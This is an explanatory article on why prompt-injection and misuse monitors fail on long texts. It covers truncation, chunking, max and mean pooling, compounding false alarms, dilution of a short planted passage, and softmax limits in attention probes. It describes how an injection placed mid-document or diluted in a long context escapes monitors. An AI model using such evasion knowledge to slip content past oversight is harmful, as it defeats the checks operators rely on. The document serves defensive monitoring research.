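# How chunking and score aggregation break monitoring of long contexts

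## Why do monitors cut long texts into pieces, and how do they reach one verdict?

A monitor is a system that reads what goes into or comes out of an AI model and flags harmful content. Companies run monitors because training a model to refuse harmful requests is not reliable enough by itself, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). When a monitor flags something, the operator may block the reply, discard the document, or pass the case to a person or a more careful monitor.

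Some monitors look for misuse, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. Others look for prompt injection, which means instructions placed in material a model reads to divert it from its user's task. Injection matters most for AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools (such as an email search or a web browser) and so read a lot of text written by strangers. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes the defence that takes the least compute, a small classifier that screens every tool output before it reaches the agent. A missed injection may redirect the agent, and a false alarm can stop a legitimate task. For example, one detector, PIGuard, gave a score of 1.00 to a harmless message confirming a password change.

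### Limits on length, time and cost

Language models and most monitors process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Unusual strings need more tokens than plain prose of similar length. In an example from *CASHEWS* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious software packages, "Hello World" takes two tokens, while the shorter code fragment "_0x50e6" takes six.

Every model has a maximum input length. For BERT, the 2018 language model from which many small classifiers descend, it is 512 tokens, or roughly 400 English words. Long inputs also require much more computation because of attention, the mechanism these models use to relate words to one another. *Actuarial Applications of Natural Language Processing Using Transformers* (Troxler and Schelldorfer, 2023) explains that for a text of T tokens, the model computes a T × T table of scores, one for each pair of positions. The table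 has about 262,000 entries at 512 tokens and 100 million at 10,000 tokens. Twenty separate 512-token tables have about 5.2 million entries in total, so cutting a 10,000-token text into pieces reduces this part of the work about nineteenfold.

Large language models accept far more, often between 200,000 and 1,000,000 tokens according to *CASHEWS*, but they are slow and expensive to run on everything. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) reports that its small injection classifier needs 11.6 milliseconds per prompt on one graphics card, compared with 387.4 for Llama Guard 3, a safety model with 8 billion parameters. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), general-purpose models acting as judges took between 1.5 and 5.9 seconds per prompt. An agent that calls dozens of tools would face that delay at each call.

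Kramár and colleagues note that checking every exchange with a model about as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited its use. The newer system flags 0.05% of traffic. It is a cascade, in which a monitor that needs little compute screens everything and passes doubtful cases to one that needs more. In an intermediate version, about a tenth of the traffic went on to the second stage.

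### One report through the procedure

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a 10,000-token report, and someone has planted a short instruction a little under two-thirds of the way through. The monitor accepts at most 512 tokens.

It begins by cutting the report into windows, stretches of fixed length that it will score separately. (A window is also called a chunk.) The distance from the start of one window to the start of the next is the stride. For a text of N tokens, a window of W and a stride of S, the number of windows is

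K = ⌈(N − W) / S⌉ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With a stride of 512 the windows lie end to end and the report yields 20 of them, the last only 272 tokens long. With a stride of 256 each window overlaps half of the one before, and the count rises to 39. Overlap costs more computation, but a sentence that one boundary would split then has a good chance of appearing whole in the neighbouring window.

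The monitor then gives each window a score, usually between 0 and 1, where a higher score means more suspicious. It scores window 13 without using windows 1 to 12 as context.

Twenty scores are not yet a verdict on the report. The rule that turns them into one number is the aggregation or pooling rule. Max pooling takes the highest score and mean pooling takes the average:

s_max = max(s₁, …, s_K)  and  s_mean = (s₁ + … + s_K) / K.

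Finally, the monitor flags the report if the result is above a threshold. The scores below are invented for illustration, with a threshold of 0.5 and the planted instruction in window 13.

| Part of the report | Score | Verdict at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 1 to 12 | 0.04 each | |
| Window 13 | 0.92 | |
| Windows 14 to 20 | 0.04 each | |
| Whole report, max pooling | 0.92 | flagged |
| Whole report, mean pooling | 0.084 | passed |

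The classifier did its job on window 13 in both cases. Only the pooling rule differs.

Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, applied this procedure to real contracts, 683 from a commercial review service and 510 from a public collection. For most of the eleven detectors they tested, they used non-overlapping windows of 512 tokens, made up of 510 tokens of text and two markers the model requires. If the last window would have been less than half the normal length, they split the final stretch evenly between the last two windows. They used max pooling, flagging a contract if any window scored above 0.5. The median contract in each collection gave 13 windows, and the longest gave 358. These counts vary by detector because detectors divide words into tokens differently. The same 683 contracts made 10,054 windows for one family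 of models and 12,185 for another.

Window sizes vary widely. The web-page detector in *BrowseSafe++* (2026) uses overlapping 512-token windows and takes the highest score, so that an injection counts equally wherever it sits on the page. DeFuse, an email detector from *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), also takes the highest score, but its windows are 15 words long and start 5 words apart, so a 2,000-word email produces 398 scores.

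### Cutting off the rest

Instead of using windows, a monitor can truncate the text, reading up to its limit and ignoring the rest. A 512-token monitor that truncates reads about 5% of the 10,000-token report, and a 2,048-token monitor reads about 20%. The planted instruction lies somewhere after token 6,144, so neither monitor reads it, and changing the threshold cannot help.

Truncation can work well in ordinary text classification. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2019) compared it with splitting the text and pooling BERT's internal representations of the pieces. On film reviews, keeping the first 128 and last 382 tokens gave an error rate of 5.42%, against 5.71% for max pooling and 5.89% for mean pooling. On Chinese news articles, 46% of which exceeded BERT's length limit, the error rates were 2.43%, 2.47% and 2.83%, in the same order. Sun and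 colleagues reasoned that the key information in an article usually sits at the beginning and end. That is a fair assumption for reviews and news, but a poor one for monitoring, because someone who wants a passage to escape notice can put it in the middle.

Truncation is nonetheless common in security tools. In October 2026 Liu re-evaluated fifteen prompt-injection detectors, running each as its developers document. Ten accept at most 512 tokens, one accepts 1,024 and four accept 2,048. Eleven truncate longer inputs. The other four, Meta's three Prompt Guard models and Sheltron, split the text into windows and take the highest window score. Sheltron's 1,024-token windows start 768 tokens apart, so neighbouring windows share 256 tokens. Liu also tested two general-purpose language models as judges and truncated the tool outputs they received to 6,000 characters.

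Different testers can feed long texts to the same detector in different ways. Liu truncates inputs to Wolf Defender at 2,048 tokens, whereas Heimann and colleagues follow the vendor's recommendation and split them into 2,048-token windows that overlap by 64. For PIGuard, too, Liu truncates the text and Heimann and colleagues split it. A detector's published error rate is therefore hard to interpret for long documents unless the tester also reports how they truncated or split the text.

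Even a monitor with a longer input limit can receive texts that exceed it. AgentDoG, a monitor that audits the actions of AI agents, removes the middle of any input over 15,360 tokens. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) tested it on records from two coding agents, and 17.3% of the inputs from one and 42.2% from the other exceeded that limit. AgentDoG's accuracy was close to chance. The missing text probably contributed, but the test could not establish it as the cause.

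A monitor can also decline to give a verdict. Google Cloud's hosted filter, Model Armor, screens up to 65,536 tokens for prompt injection. If a longer text produces no match, the filter reports that it skipped detection because the text exceeded the limit. This is less misleading than a silent pass, but the customer's software still has to handle that result sensibly.

### Measuring the errors

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless documents that a monitor flags. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful documents that it misses. Recall, or the true positive rate, is one minus the FNR. Raising the threshold can lower both the FPR and recall, but it can't raise either.

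The AUC (or AUROC) needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful document scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. It covers all possible thresholds, including many that no operator would accept, so a monitor with a good AUC can still be useless. In Liu's results, PIGuard had an AUC of 0.83 on AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks. At the default threshold of 0.5, it caught 73.1% of the tool outputs that contained injections, for an FNR of 26.9%, and flagged 20.0% of the harmless ones. With the threshold raised until PIGuard flagged only 1% of harmless outputs, recall fell to 2.1%.

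Even that last figure is optimistic, because Liu chose the threshold on the same harmless outputs used for the test. An operator has to set the threshold in advance, as *BrowseSafe++* does on separate calibration data. For long texts, the FPR can also be measured per window or per document, and a monitor can do very well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Activation probes

Pooling is still necessary when the text isn't cut. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input instead of the text. The model computes them anyway, so only the probe itself requires extra computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that probes on a 70-billion-parameter model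 performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with around a millionth of the computation.

The simplest probe is linear. Write xⱼ for the activations at token j and w for a list of weights that the developers learn from labelled examples. The token's score is the product w·xⱼ, and Kramár and colleagues define the score of a whole prompt of n tokens under mean pooling as

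f = (1/n) (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ).

A standard function then maps f to a value between 0 and 1 so that it can be compared with the threshold. A probe produces 10,000 scores for the 10,000-token report, while the window-based monitor produced 20. Unlike the score for an isolated window, a probe's score can reflect information from thousands of tokens earlier, because the model has already processed the preceding text when it computes the activations at a given token.

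Like the developer of a windowed monitor, the developer of a probe has to choose a pooling rule, but has more options. McKenzie and colleagues tried the mean, the maximum, the last token's score alone, and two weighted averages. One average uses weights set by the scores themselves, and the other, the attention probe, uses weights from a rule learned in training. They also tried the highest rolling mean, which averages every run of 40 consecutive tokens and keeps the largest result. This is the same as the window procedure with a window of 40 tokens and a stride of 1.

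Monitors use rolling averages because individual token scores are noisy. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a single token with an extremely high score could flag an entire exchange, so they average over neighbouring tokens during training. Averaging over the whole text would suppress such outliers more thoroughly, but it would also suppress the signal from a planted sentence, which is only a few dozen tokens among 10,000.

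The procedure can fail on long texts in three ways. Under max pooling, each additional window is another chance for a harmless document to cross the threshold, so false alarms increase with length. Under mean pooling, harmless text dilutes the effect of a short harmful passage on the score. And when the harm lies in the connection between distant passages, each window may look harmless by itself, leaving no high score to pool.

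## Why do false alarms rise with the length of a document?

Under max pooling, a monitor passes a harmless document only if every one of its windows scores below the threshold. Suppose each harmless window has a probability p of crossing the threshold by mistake. Suppose also that the windows are independent, so an alarm in one makes an alarm in another neither more nor less likely. One window stays below the threshold with probability 1 − p, two windows with probability (1 − p)², and N windows with probability (1 − p)^N. The false positive rate for the whole document is what remains:

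FPR = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows would raise a false alarm on 12% of harmless contracts with 13 windows, the median length in the study by Heimann and colleagues. The rate rises to 97% at 358 windows, the length of their longest contract, and to 98% at 402 windows, the length of an example document in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*.

When N × p is small, the FPR is close to N × p, so doubling the length roughly doubles the rate. The rise slows as the rate approaches 100%. With p at 1%, a harmless document with 69 windows has a 50% chance of a false alarm. The FPR also depends on how the monitor splits the text. For the 10,000-token report from the earlier example, the FPR by this formula is 18% with 20 end-to-end windows and 32% with 39 half-overlapping windows.

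### One detector at seven lengths

DeFuse, the email detector from the same paper, is a good test of the formula because its 15-word windows start only 5 words apart, so even a 500-word email has 98 of them. The developers made 500 harmless and 500 injected documents at each of seven lengths. They cut all of these from one pool of Hillary Clinton's emails to keep the vocabulary similar across lengths, and they left the threshold at 0.5.

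The table gives their results and two calculated columns. One is the value of p implied by each observed FPR, p = 1 − (1 − FPR)^(1/N). The other is the FPR that the formula predicts if p is 2% at every length.

| Words | Windows (harmless document) | AUC | Observed FPR | Implied p | FPR if p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1.0000 | 6.4% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| 50 | 8 | 1.0000 | 17.0% | 2.3% | 14.9% |
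| 100 | 18 | 0.9999 | 30.6% | 2.0% | 30.5% |
| 250 | 48 | 0.9997 | 58.4% | 1.8% | 62.1% |
| 500 | 98 | 0.9996 | 85.6% | 2.0% | 86.2% |
| 1,000 | 198 | 0.9986 | 98.4% | 2.1% | 98.2% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 0.9978 | 100.0% | – | 99.97% |

As documents grow from 50 words to 1,000, the number of windows increases about 25-fold, but the implied p stays between 1.8% and 2.3%. At 2,000 words, about one harmless document in 3,000 should pass by the formula, which is consistent with none of the 500 passing. Only the 20-word documents clearly don't fit the formula.

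The calculation has to use the window counts for harmless documents. The paper's table of false positive rates lists the counts for injected documents, which have four more windows because of the added passage. Using those counts would make p appear to rise from 1.1% at 20 words to 2.0% at 1,000, and make the formula appear to fit badly.

An error rate of 2% per window is high for a detector with an AUC this good, and the training data may be part of the reason. The developers trained DeFuse on isolated injections and whole harmless emails, not on the harmless 15-word fragments it scores in use.

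The AUC hardly falls because it compares injected and harmless documents of the same length. The top score of a long harmless document is usually above 0.5, but the top score of an injected one is usually higher. At 2,000 words, the detector flags every document at a threshold of 0.5, while a threshold just above the highest-scoring harmless document would have caught 96.8% of the injected ones with no false alarms. However, that threshold could only be chosen after seeing the scores.

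The placement of the threshold explains most of the worse results on long documents. The paper attributes them entirely to this, but DeFuse also gets slightly worse at ranking injected documents above harmless ones. To catch every injected document, it would have to flag 0.2% of harmless documents at 20 words and 29.6% at 2,000. A few injections become hard to separate from the highest-scoring harmless text, but they barely change an average over all thresholds.

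The effect comes from taking the maximum, and other pooling rules can instead make false alarms more common in shorter texts. Some detectors of AI-written text average a score over all tokens, and this average is noisy when there are only a few tokens. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) reports that one such detector, Binoculars, flagged 29.4% of 10-token human-written passages when it used a threshold suited to long text, against a target FPR of 5%.

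### Is it length or subject matter?

DeFuse's developers also tested the detector on other kinds of text. They set a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless emails from Enron, the company whose emails they had used for training, and applied it to four other collections: Clinton's emails, web pages from C4, Wikipedia articles, and GovReport, a set of long reports by two agencies that work for the US Congress. They ran the test once with every text cropped to 100 words and once at full length, setting a new Enron threshold each time.

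If 38 windows give an FPR of 5%, then (1 − p)^38 = 0.95, and a document of N windows should have an FPR of 1 − 0.95^(N/38). The prediction column below uses this formula.

| Collection | Median words | Windows | Observed FPR, cropped to 100 words | Predicted FPR, full length | Observed FPR, full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 200 | 38 | 3.6% | 5% (target) | 5.8% |
| Clinton | 200 | 38 | 6.3% | 5% | 9.3% |
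| C4 | 212 | 40 | 6.3% | 5% | 17.7% |
| Wikipedia | 979 | 193 | 8.5% | 23% | 46.0% |
| GovReport | 6,690 | 1,335 | 5.5% | 84% | 83.9% |

The paper concludes that the rise at full length is "a window-count effect, not a domain effect". GovReport fits that explanation very well, but the other collections don't. Clinton's emails have the same median length as Enron's, yet DeFuse flagged them 1.6 times as often. The median C4 page is only two windows longer than the median Enron email, yet DeFuse flagged C4 pages three times as often. The observed rate on Wikipedia was double the prediction.

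One likely reason is domain shift, meaning that the new text differs from the text used to set the threshold. The results at 100 words show some of this shift, because every document there has the same number of windows. The false alarm rate was 8.5% for Wikipedia and 3.6% for Enron. Wikipedia's windows therefore set off about 2.4 times as many false alarms, and that difference compounds with length just as p does.

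One can combine the two effects by assuming that each collection's windows differ from Enron's by the same factor at full length as at 100 words. This gives a range of predictions for each collection, because the calculation can start from either the 5% target or Enron's measured rates. The range for Wikipedia is 36% to 52%, which includes the observed 46.0%, and the range for Clinton's emails is 6% to 10%, which includes the observed 9.3%. The range for C4 is 7% to 11%, well below the observed 17.7%, and the range for GovReport is 86% to 96%, slightly above the observed rate.

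Another experiment in the paper shows that subject matter can cause false alarms even when a detector doesn't split the text into windows. The experiment used retrained versions of two existing detectors, Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard, which read each text in one pass. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 47.2% of harmless Wikipedia texts, and PIGuard flagged 39.2%. Prompt Guard 2's false alarm rate on every other collection was at most 3%. These detectors work differently from DeFuse, so the result doesn't prove that DeFuse has the same weakness, but it makes an effect of subject matter hard to rule out.

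Uneven document lengths could explain some of the remaining gap between the predicted and observed FPR. The paper's window counts correspond to a document of median length, while the observed FPR is an average over documents of all lengths. Suppose nine pages in ten have 40 windows and one in ten has 1,000. The formula predicts an FPR of 5% for the median page, which has 40 windows, but 74% for the long pages, which raises the average to 12%. A collection of web pages could easily contain a minority of very long ones, which would help to explain C4's high rate.

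The close match for GovReport is less impressive because its documents vary in length. *Efficient Attentions for Long Document Summarization* (2021), which introduced the collection, reports an average of 9,409 words per document, well above the median of 6,690 in DeFuse's test. A document of average length would have about 1,880 windows and a predicted FPR of 92%. The agreement between 84% and 83.9% is therefore partly due to the choice of the median, and probably partly due to luck.

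The number of windows explains most of the false alarms on GovReport, about half of those on Wikipedia, and almost none of the difference between C4 and Enron. An operator who corrected the threshold for length alone would still get far more false alarms than planned on some kinds of text. A cleaner test would measure FPR at several lengths within each collection, as the developers did for Clinton's emails.

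### Windows that raise alarms together

The formula assumes that windows are independent, but overlapping windows aren't. Every word falls in three of DeFuse's windows, except near the ends of a document. One odd phrase can therefore set off alarms in three windows, but these count as one alarm for the document.

Statisticians describe this kind of clustering with a number called the extremal index, θ, which lies between 0 and 1. As Lebedev (2020), in *Extremal Indices in the Series Scheme and their Applications*, explains, the maximum of n related values behaves, for large n, like the maximum of θn independent ones. The values that cross a high threshold arrive in clusters with an average size of 1/θ. For a monitor, this changes the formula to

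FPR ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^(θN).

If false alarms always came in groups of three, θ would be one third, and the 398 windows of a 2,000-word document would count as about 133 independent windows. With p at 1%, the FPR would fall from 98% to 74%. Overlapping windows therefore produce a lower FPR than the same number of independent windows would, but 74% is still far too high.

An operator can't simply divide the number of windows by three, though, because clustering can depend on the threshold. *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) notes that normally distributed values have an extremal index of 1, the same as independent values, if their correlation fades quickly enough with distance. Two neighbouring scores may usually rise and fall together, but when one is extremely high, the other is unlikely to be quite as high. If a monitor's scores behave this way, overlapping windows add almost as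 many false alarms as independent windows would at the very strict thresholds that long documents require. Classifier scores may not be normally distributed, so developers have to check this on real harmless text.

The good fit in DeFuse's length test is little evidence that its windows are independent. A higher p combined with a lower θ gives almost the same curve, so the 2% in the table is roughly θ × p, and the true error rate of a single window could be higher. The results for 20-word documents suggest that it is. A rate of 2% predicts that about 20 of the 500 would be flagged, but the observed FPR amounts to 32. If a document's first window has a 4.5% chance of a false alarm and each later one adds only a 2% chance, the predictions come close to the observed rates at most lengths, including 20 words. Overlap would produce this pattern, since each new window contains only five new words.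 But the evidence for this pattern is limited to a difference of about 12 documents.

Alarms can also cluster across a whole document, because documents tend to repeat the same words. Church's *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation* measured this repetition in Associated Press news stories. The chance that a story mentioned Noriega, the deposed ruler of Panama, was about 0.6%, but once a story had mentioned him, the chance of a second mention was about 75%. A detector that reacts to certain words may therefore raise an alarm on every page of a manual on email forwarding and on no page of a novel.

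This kind of clustering reduces the share of documents with false alarms. In an extreme case, one document in ten has an error rate of 10% per window and the rest have none. The average error rate is then 1% per window, and for documents of 100 windows the simple formula gives an FPR of 63%. The true FPR is about 10%, because the monitor flags nearly every document of the error-prone kind, such as manuals on email forwarding, and no others.

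DeFuse's length test probably understates this kind of clustering. The median Clinton email has 200 words, so a 2,000-word slice of the pooled emails usually contains several messages on different subjects. A single long report is more likely to stay on one subject. This may partly explain why GovReport's observed rate is slightly below the combined prediction for length and domain, although uneven lengths could have the same effect.

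### Why the highest harmless score creeps up

The same problem appears when an operator tries to hold the FPR steady. The more windows a harmless document has, the higher its top score tends to be, so the threshold has to rise. For a target document-level FPR of α, the error rate allowed per window is

p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N).

To keep the false alarm rate at 5% for a document with 398 windows, the false alarm rate per window, p, must be about 0.013%. DeFuse's rate at the default threshold is 2%, roughly 150 times higher.

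How far the threshold has to rise depends on how quickly high scores become rare. If window scores followed a normal distribution, a 5% FPR would require a threshold 1.64 standard deviations above the mean for one window, 2.80 for 20 windows and 3.65 for 398. The top score rises more slowly as windows are added. DeFuse's thresholds also rose with length. The one meant to give a 5% FPR on Enron emails was 0.8985 when the emails were cropped to 100 words and 0.9379 at full length.

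Biologists dealt with this problem in the 1990s, when they began to search large databases of DNA and protein sequences. A search program compares a query with every sequence in the database and scores the best-matching stretch in each, which amounts to max pooling. Longer sequences offer more places for a good match to occur by chance. *The Statistics of Sequence Similarity Scores*, a tutorial from the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, explains that doubling the length of a sequence should double the number of chance matches that reach a given score. It also warns against judging the best of many results as if it came from a single trial. A match that has a 0.0001 probability of occurring by chance in one trial has a probability of about 0.1 of occurring at least once in 1,000 trials.

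The search program BLAST builds length into its formula. As *A BLAST from the past* sets out, the probability that a random query of length n and a random database sequence of length l contain a match scoring at least s is approximately

1 − exp(−K n l e^(−λs)),

where K and λ are constants. This is the compounding formula in another form. When p is small, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np), and here the product n × l takes the place of the number of windows, while Ke^(−λs) takes the place of p. Because high scores become exponentially rarer, each doubling of length raises the score needed for a given probability by the same amount, ln 2 / λ.

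Pearson (1998), in *Empirical Statistical Estimates for Sequence Similarity Searches*, estimated the correction from the data. He grouped database sequences by the logarithm of their length, found the average score in each group, and fitted a straight line through the averages. He also removed unusually high scores, which might come from true relatives of the query. Each sequence's corrected score is the number of standard deviations its raw score lies above or below the line, rescaled to have an average of 50.

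In one of his searches, the query was a mouse enzyme, glutathione transferase. Spectrin, an unrelated protein 2,137 residues long, got a raw score of 108 and outranked a related fruit-fly enzyme of 209 residues, which scored 100. After the length correction, the fruit-fly enzyme scored 126.3 and spectrin 113.4. Across 110 protein families, searches with length-corrected scores were significantly better than searches with raw ones.

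A monitor that applies one threshold to documents of all lengths holds a long harmless report to the same cutoff as a short email containing an injection. The report can score higher than the email just because it is longer. An AUC measured separately at each length can't reveal this problem, because it only compares documents of similar length. DeFuse recommends length-aware thresholds for this reason.

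Correcting for length doesn't remove false matches caused by a protein's composition. NCBI warns that up to a quarter of the residues in proteins lie in regions with a very lopsided composition. Two such regions can match extremely well for reasons unrelated to common ancestry, so BLAST filters them out separately. DeFuse's results on Wikipedia suggest that monitors have a similar problem, since some harmless text scores higher than other harmless text of the same length.

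### Alarms per document and alarms per page

Longer documents produce more false alarms because they contain more text, but the expected number per page stays the same. The expected number per document is N × p, even when the windows are correlated. At DeFuse's default threshold, this formula gives about two alarms for a harmless 500-word email and eight for a 2,000-word one, or about one for every 250 words in both. Splitting the longer email into four would leave the reader with about as many alarms to check.

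The same distinction applies in sequence search, where BLAST reports the expected number of chance matches instead of the probability of at least one. NCBI explains that expected counts of 5 and 10 are easier to tell apart than the corresponding probabilities, 0.993 and 0.99995. Similarly, once a document-level FPR is near 100%, it no longer distinguishes a document with five false alarms from one with fifty.

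How much the constant rate of false alarms per page matters depends on what happens after a flag. If the monitor sends only the suspicious passage to a person or a second model, the review work grows in proportion to the text, as most text-processing work does. DeFuse can support this because it identifies the window with the highest score. An operator could also remove the passage and let the agent read the rest.

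If a flag blocks the whole document, the relevant false positive rate (FPR) is the one per document. At the full-length threshold, which was supposed to give a 5% FPR, an agent would lose five out of six harmless GovReport documents, and as few as 15 words could be enough to block each one. A cascade has a similar problem if the first monitor passes on entire documents. At the default threshold, DeFuse would send every 2,000-word email to the second stage, so the operator would pay to run both monitors on these emails and save nothing.

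False alarms can also compound over a unit larger than a document, such as an agent's session. When *Defusing Explosive Prompts* tests detectors on agents, it counts an attack as blocked if the detector flags any tool output in the session. The paper notes that this doesn't measure how useful the agent remains. By the compounding formula, a detector with a 1% FPR per tool output would interrupt 33% of harmless sessions in which the agent reads 40 outputs. A max-pooled probe scores every token, so a million-token prompt contains a million chances of a false alarm, although neighbouring tokens are far from independent.

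Even when reviewers read only the flagged passage, they have to check more false alarms for each real attack if documents are long. An attacker needs only one passage, however long the document is. Suppose that one in 1,000 documents contains an injection and that DeFuse runs at its default threshold. If the documents are 20 words long, reviewers would check about 64 harmless documents for each real injection. At 2,000 words, they would check about 8,000 harmless windows. The false alarm rate per page is nearly the same, but there are 100 times as many words to search for each attack.

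## Why does averaging hide a short harmful passage?

Under mean pooling, longer documents don't produce more false alarms. One odd window among 400 barely changes the average, so the scores of harmless documents vary less as they get longer. But a harmful window barely changes the average either. In the 10,000-token report, the window with the planted instruction scored 0.88 higher than each of the other 19, which raised the average by 0.88 / 20 = 0.044. With a threshold of 0.5, mean pooling would have missed the instruction even if the report had contained only one other, harmless window, because the average would have been 0.48.

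This weakening is called dilution, and it also occurs outside safety monitoring. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which tests classifiers for environmental, social and governance topics, notes that averaging dilutes signals active in only a few tokens.

### How fast the signal fades

Suppose a probe scores each of the n tokens in a text, and k of them belong to a harmful passage. Harmful tokens score D higher on average than harmless ones. Individual scores also vary at random around these averages, with a standard deviation of s. The harmful passage raises the mean score of the text by

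signal = kD / n.

If a text doubles in length and a harmful passage in it stays the same length, the passage contributes half as much to the average score. A monitor with a fixed threshold will miss the passage once the text is long enough.

An operator could use a lower threshold for longer texts, because their averages vary less. If the token scores are independent, the standard deviation of the mean, known as its standard error, is s/√n. Dividing the signal by the standard error gives

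z = kD / (s√n).

The value z is the number of standard errors by which a harmful text's expected score exceeds a harmless text's. As the text's length n grows, the gap between the expected scores shrinks as 1/n but the standard error shrinks only as 1/√n, so z halves each time the text becomes four times longer. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless texts has to be 2.33 standard errors above their average score, so a harmful text with a z of 2.33 has an even chance of being missed.

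The table shows this calculation for a 200-token passage with D = 4s. The fixed threshold gives a 1% FPR at 2,000 tokens. The last column uses a new threshold at each length to keep the FPR at 1%.

| Tokens | Signal | Standard error | z | Recall, fixed threshold | Recall, threshold reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.4s | 0.022s | 17.9 | about 100% | about 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.08s | 0.010s | 8.0 | 99.7% | about 100% |
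| 20,000 | 0.04s | 0.0071s | 5.7 | 4% | about 100% |
| 50,000 | 0.016s | 0.0045s | 3.6 | about 0% | 89% |
| 100,000 | 0.008s | 0.0032s | 2.5 | about 0% | 58% |
| 900,000 | 0.0009s | 0.0011s | 0.84 | about 0% | 7% |

With the fixed threshold, recall collapses between 10,000 and 20,000 tokens. If the threshold is reset, recall doesn't fall to 50% until about 118,000 tokens. At 900,000 tokens the AUC would still be 0.72, well above guessing, but the monitor would miss 93% of harmful texts.

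The token scores still contain strong evidence at that length. The average of the 200 harmful tokens alone would be 57 standard errors above the harmless average, however long the rest of the text was. The evidence disappears only because the monitor averages those tokens with 899,800 others. (If harmful tokens made up a constant share of the text, z would grow with length, and averaging would work well.)

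### Scores that rise and fall together

The calculation of z assumes that token scores are independent. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) makes the same simplifying assumption about its token scores for answers without hallucinations. But real scores are often correlated. *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-written text, found that tokens closer together have more similar scores in both English and Chinese.

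Correlation between neighbouring tokens' scores makes the average noisier. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of ρ that fades geometrically with distance, averaging n tokens reduces the noise only as much as averaging n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones would. When ρ is 0.9, this is n/19. In the example, z would fall from 17.9 to 4.1 at 2,000 tokens, and from 0.84 to 0.19 at 900,000.

Correlation that lasts through the whole document does more damage. A harmless chemistry textbook, for example, might score slightly high on every page. If a share r of the variance is common to all the tokens in a document, the standard error of the mean becomes

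s√(r + (1 − r)/n),

which never falls below s√r, however long the document is. With r at just 1%, z would be 3.9 at 2,000 tokens and 0.80 at 10,000. With independent scores, it wouldn't fall that low until about a million tokens. Once the shared part dominates the noise, z shrinks as 1/n even if the operator resets the threshold.

Language models' activations do have a part that is shared across positions in a text. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured how the similarity between activations at two positions changes with distance, using five open models and two collections of English text. In deep layers, the similarity fell slowly with distance and then levelled off above zero. This plateau remained when they shuffled the tokens, so it comes from differences between whole texts. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found that the preceding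 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activations.

Neither study measured the scores of a safety probe. A probe uses only one direction in the activations, and scores along that direction may be more or less correlated than the activations as a whole. An operator can check by measuring the standard deviation of the average scores of long harmless texts and comparing it with s/√n, the value expected if the scores were independent.

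Long-lasting correlation could also make a harmful passage easier to detect. Activations at later tokens can reflect the passage, so those tokens may score slightly higher too, and this added signal wouldn't necessarily shrink as the context grows. But Kramár and colleagues found that a mean-pooled probe missed nearly all the attacks in very long prompts, so any such increase was too small to push those averages over their threshold.

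### Attention weights spread out too

An attention probe learns how to weight the tokens, so it could in principle ignore the harmless text. For each token, it computes a number called a logit, which is separate from the token's harm score. The softmax function turns the logits into weights by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of them all. If the logits of harmful tokens are all higher than those of harmless tokens by a gap g, the harmful passage receives this share of the total weight:

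share = k e^g / (k e^g + n − k).

The share is one half when the gap g equals ln((n − k)/k). A 200-token passage therefore needs a gap of 2.2 in a 2,000-token text and 8.4 in a 900,000-token text. For a single token among N, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the required gap as about ln N, which is 13.7 at 900,000 tokens.

A probe that has learned a gap of 2.2 would give the passage half the total weight at 2,000 tokens and 0.2% at 900,000. With D = 4s, the signal would drop from 2s to 0.008s, which is still nine times the signal from a plain average at the longer length. If the scores were independent and the operator reset the threshold, this signal would be enough to detect the passage, with a z of about 7.5. But if 1% of the variance were common to the whole document, z would be only 0.08. With a threshold chosen on short texts, the probe would miss the passage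 in both cases.

Training on short texts does little to widen the gap. At 2,000 tokens, a gap of 5 already gives the passage 94% of the weight. Widening the gap to 8.4 raises that to 99.8%, which hardly affects the training error. At 900,000 tokens, the same two gaps give the passage 3% and 50% of the weight.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. If the highest and lowest logits differ by at most δ, no token's weight in a text of n tokens can exceed e^δ/n, so every weight must shrink towards zero as the text grows. They also trained a small network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention concentrated on the right item at those sizes, but the weights became closer to equal as they kept doubling the number of items.

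When two of Google's Gemma models processed about 4,000 tokens of code, the spread δ averaged 5.7 across attention heads in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger one. With a spread of 5.7, a 200-token passage could receive at most 6% of the weight in a 900,000-token text. Some heads had much wider spreads, up to 14.8 in the smaller model and 32.7 in the larger. These heads are parts of the language models, and a separately trained probe could also learn a wider spread, so the averages show only that a gap of 8.4 would be unusually large.

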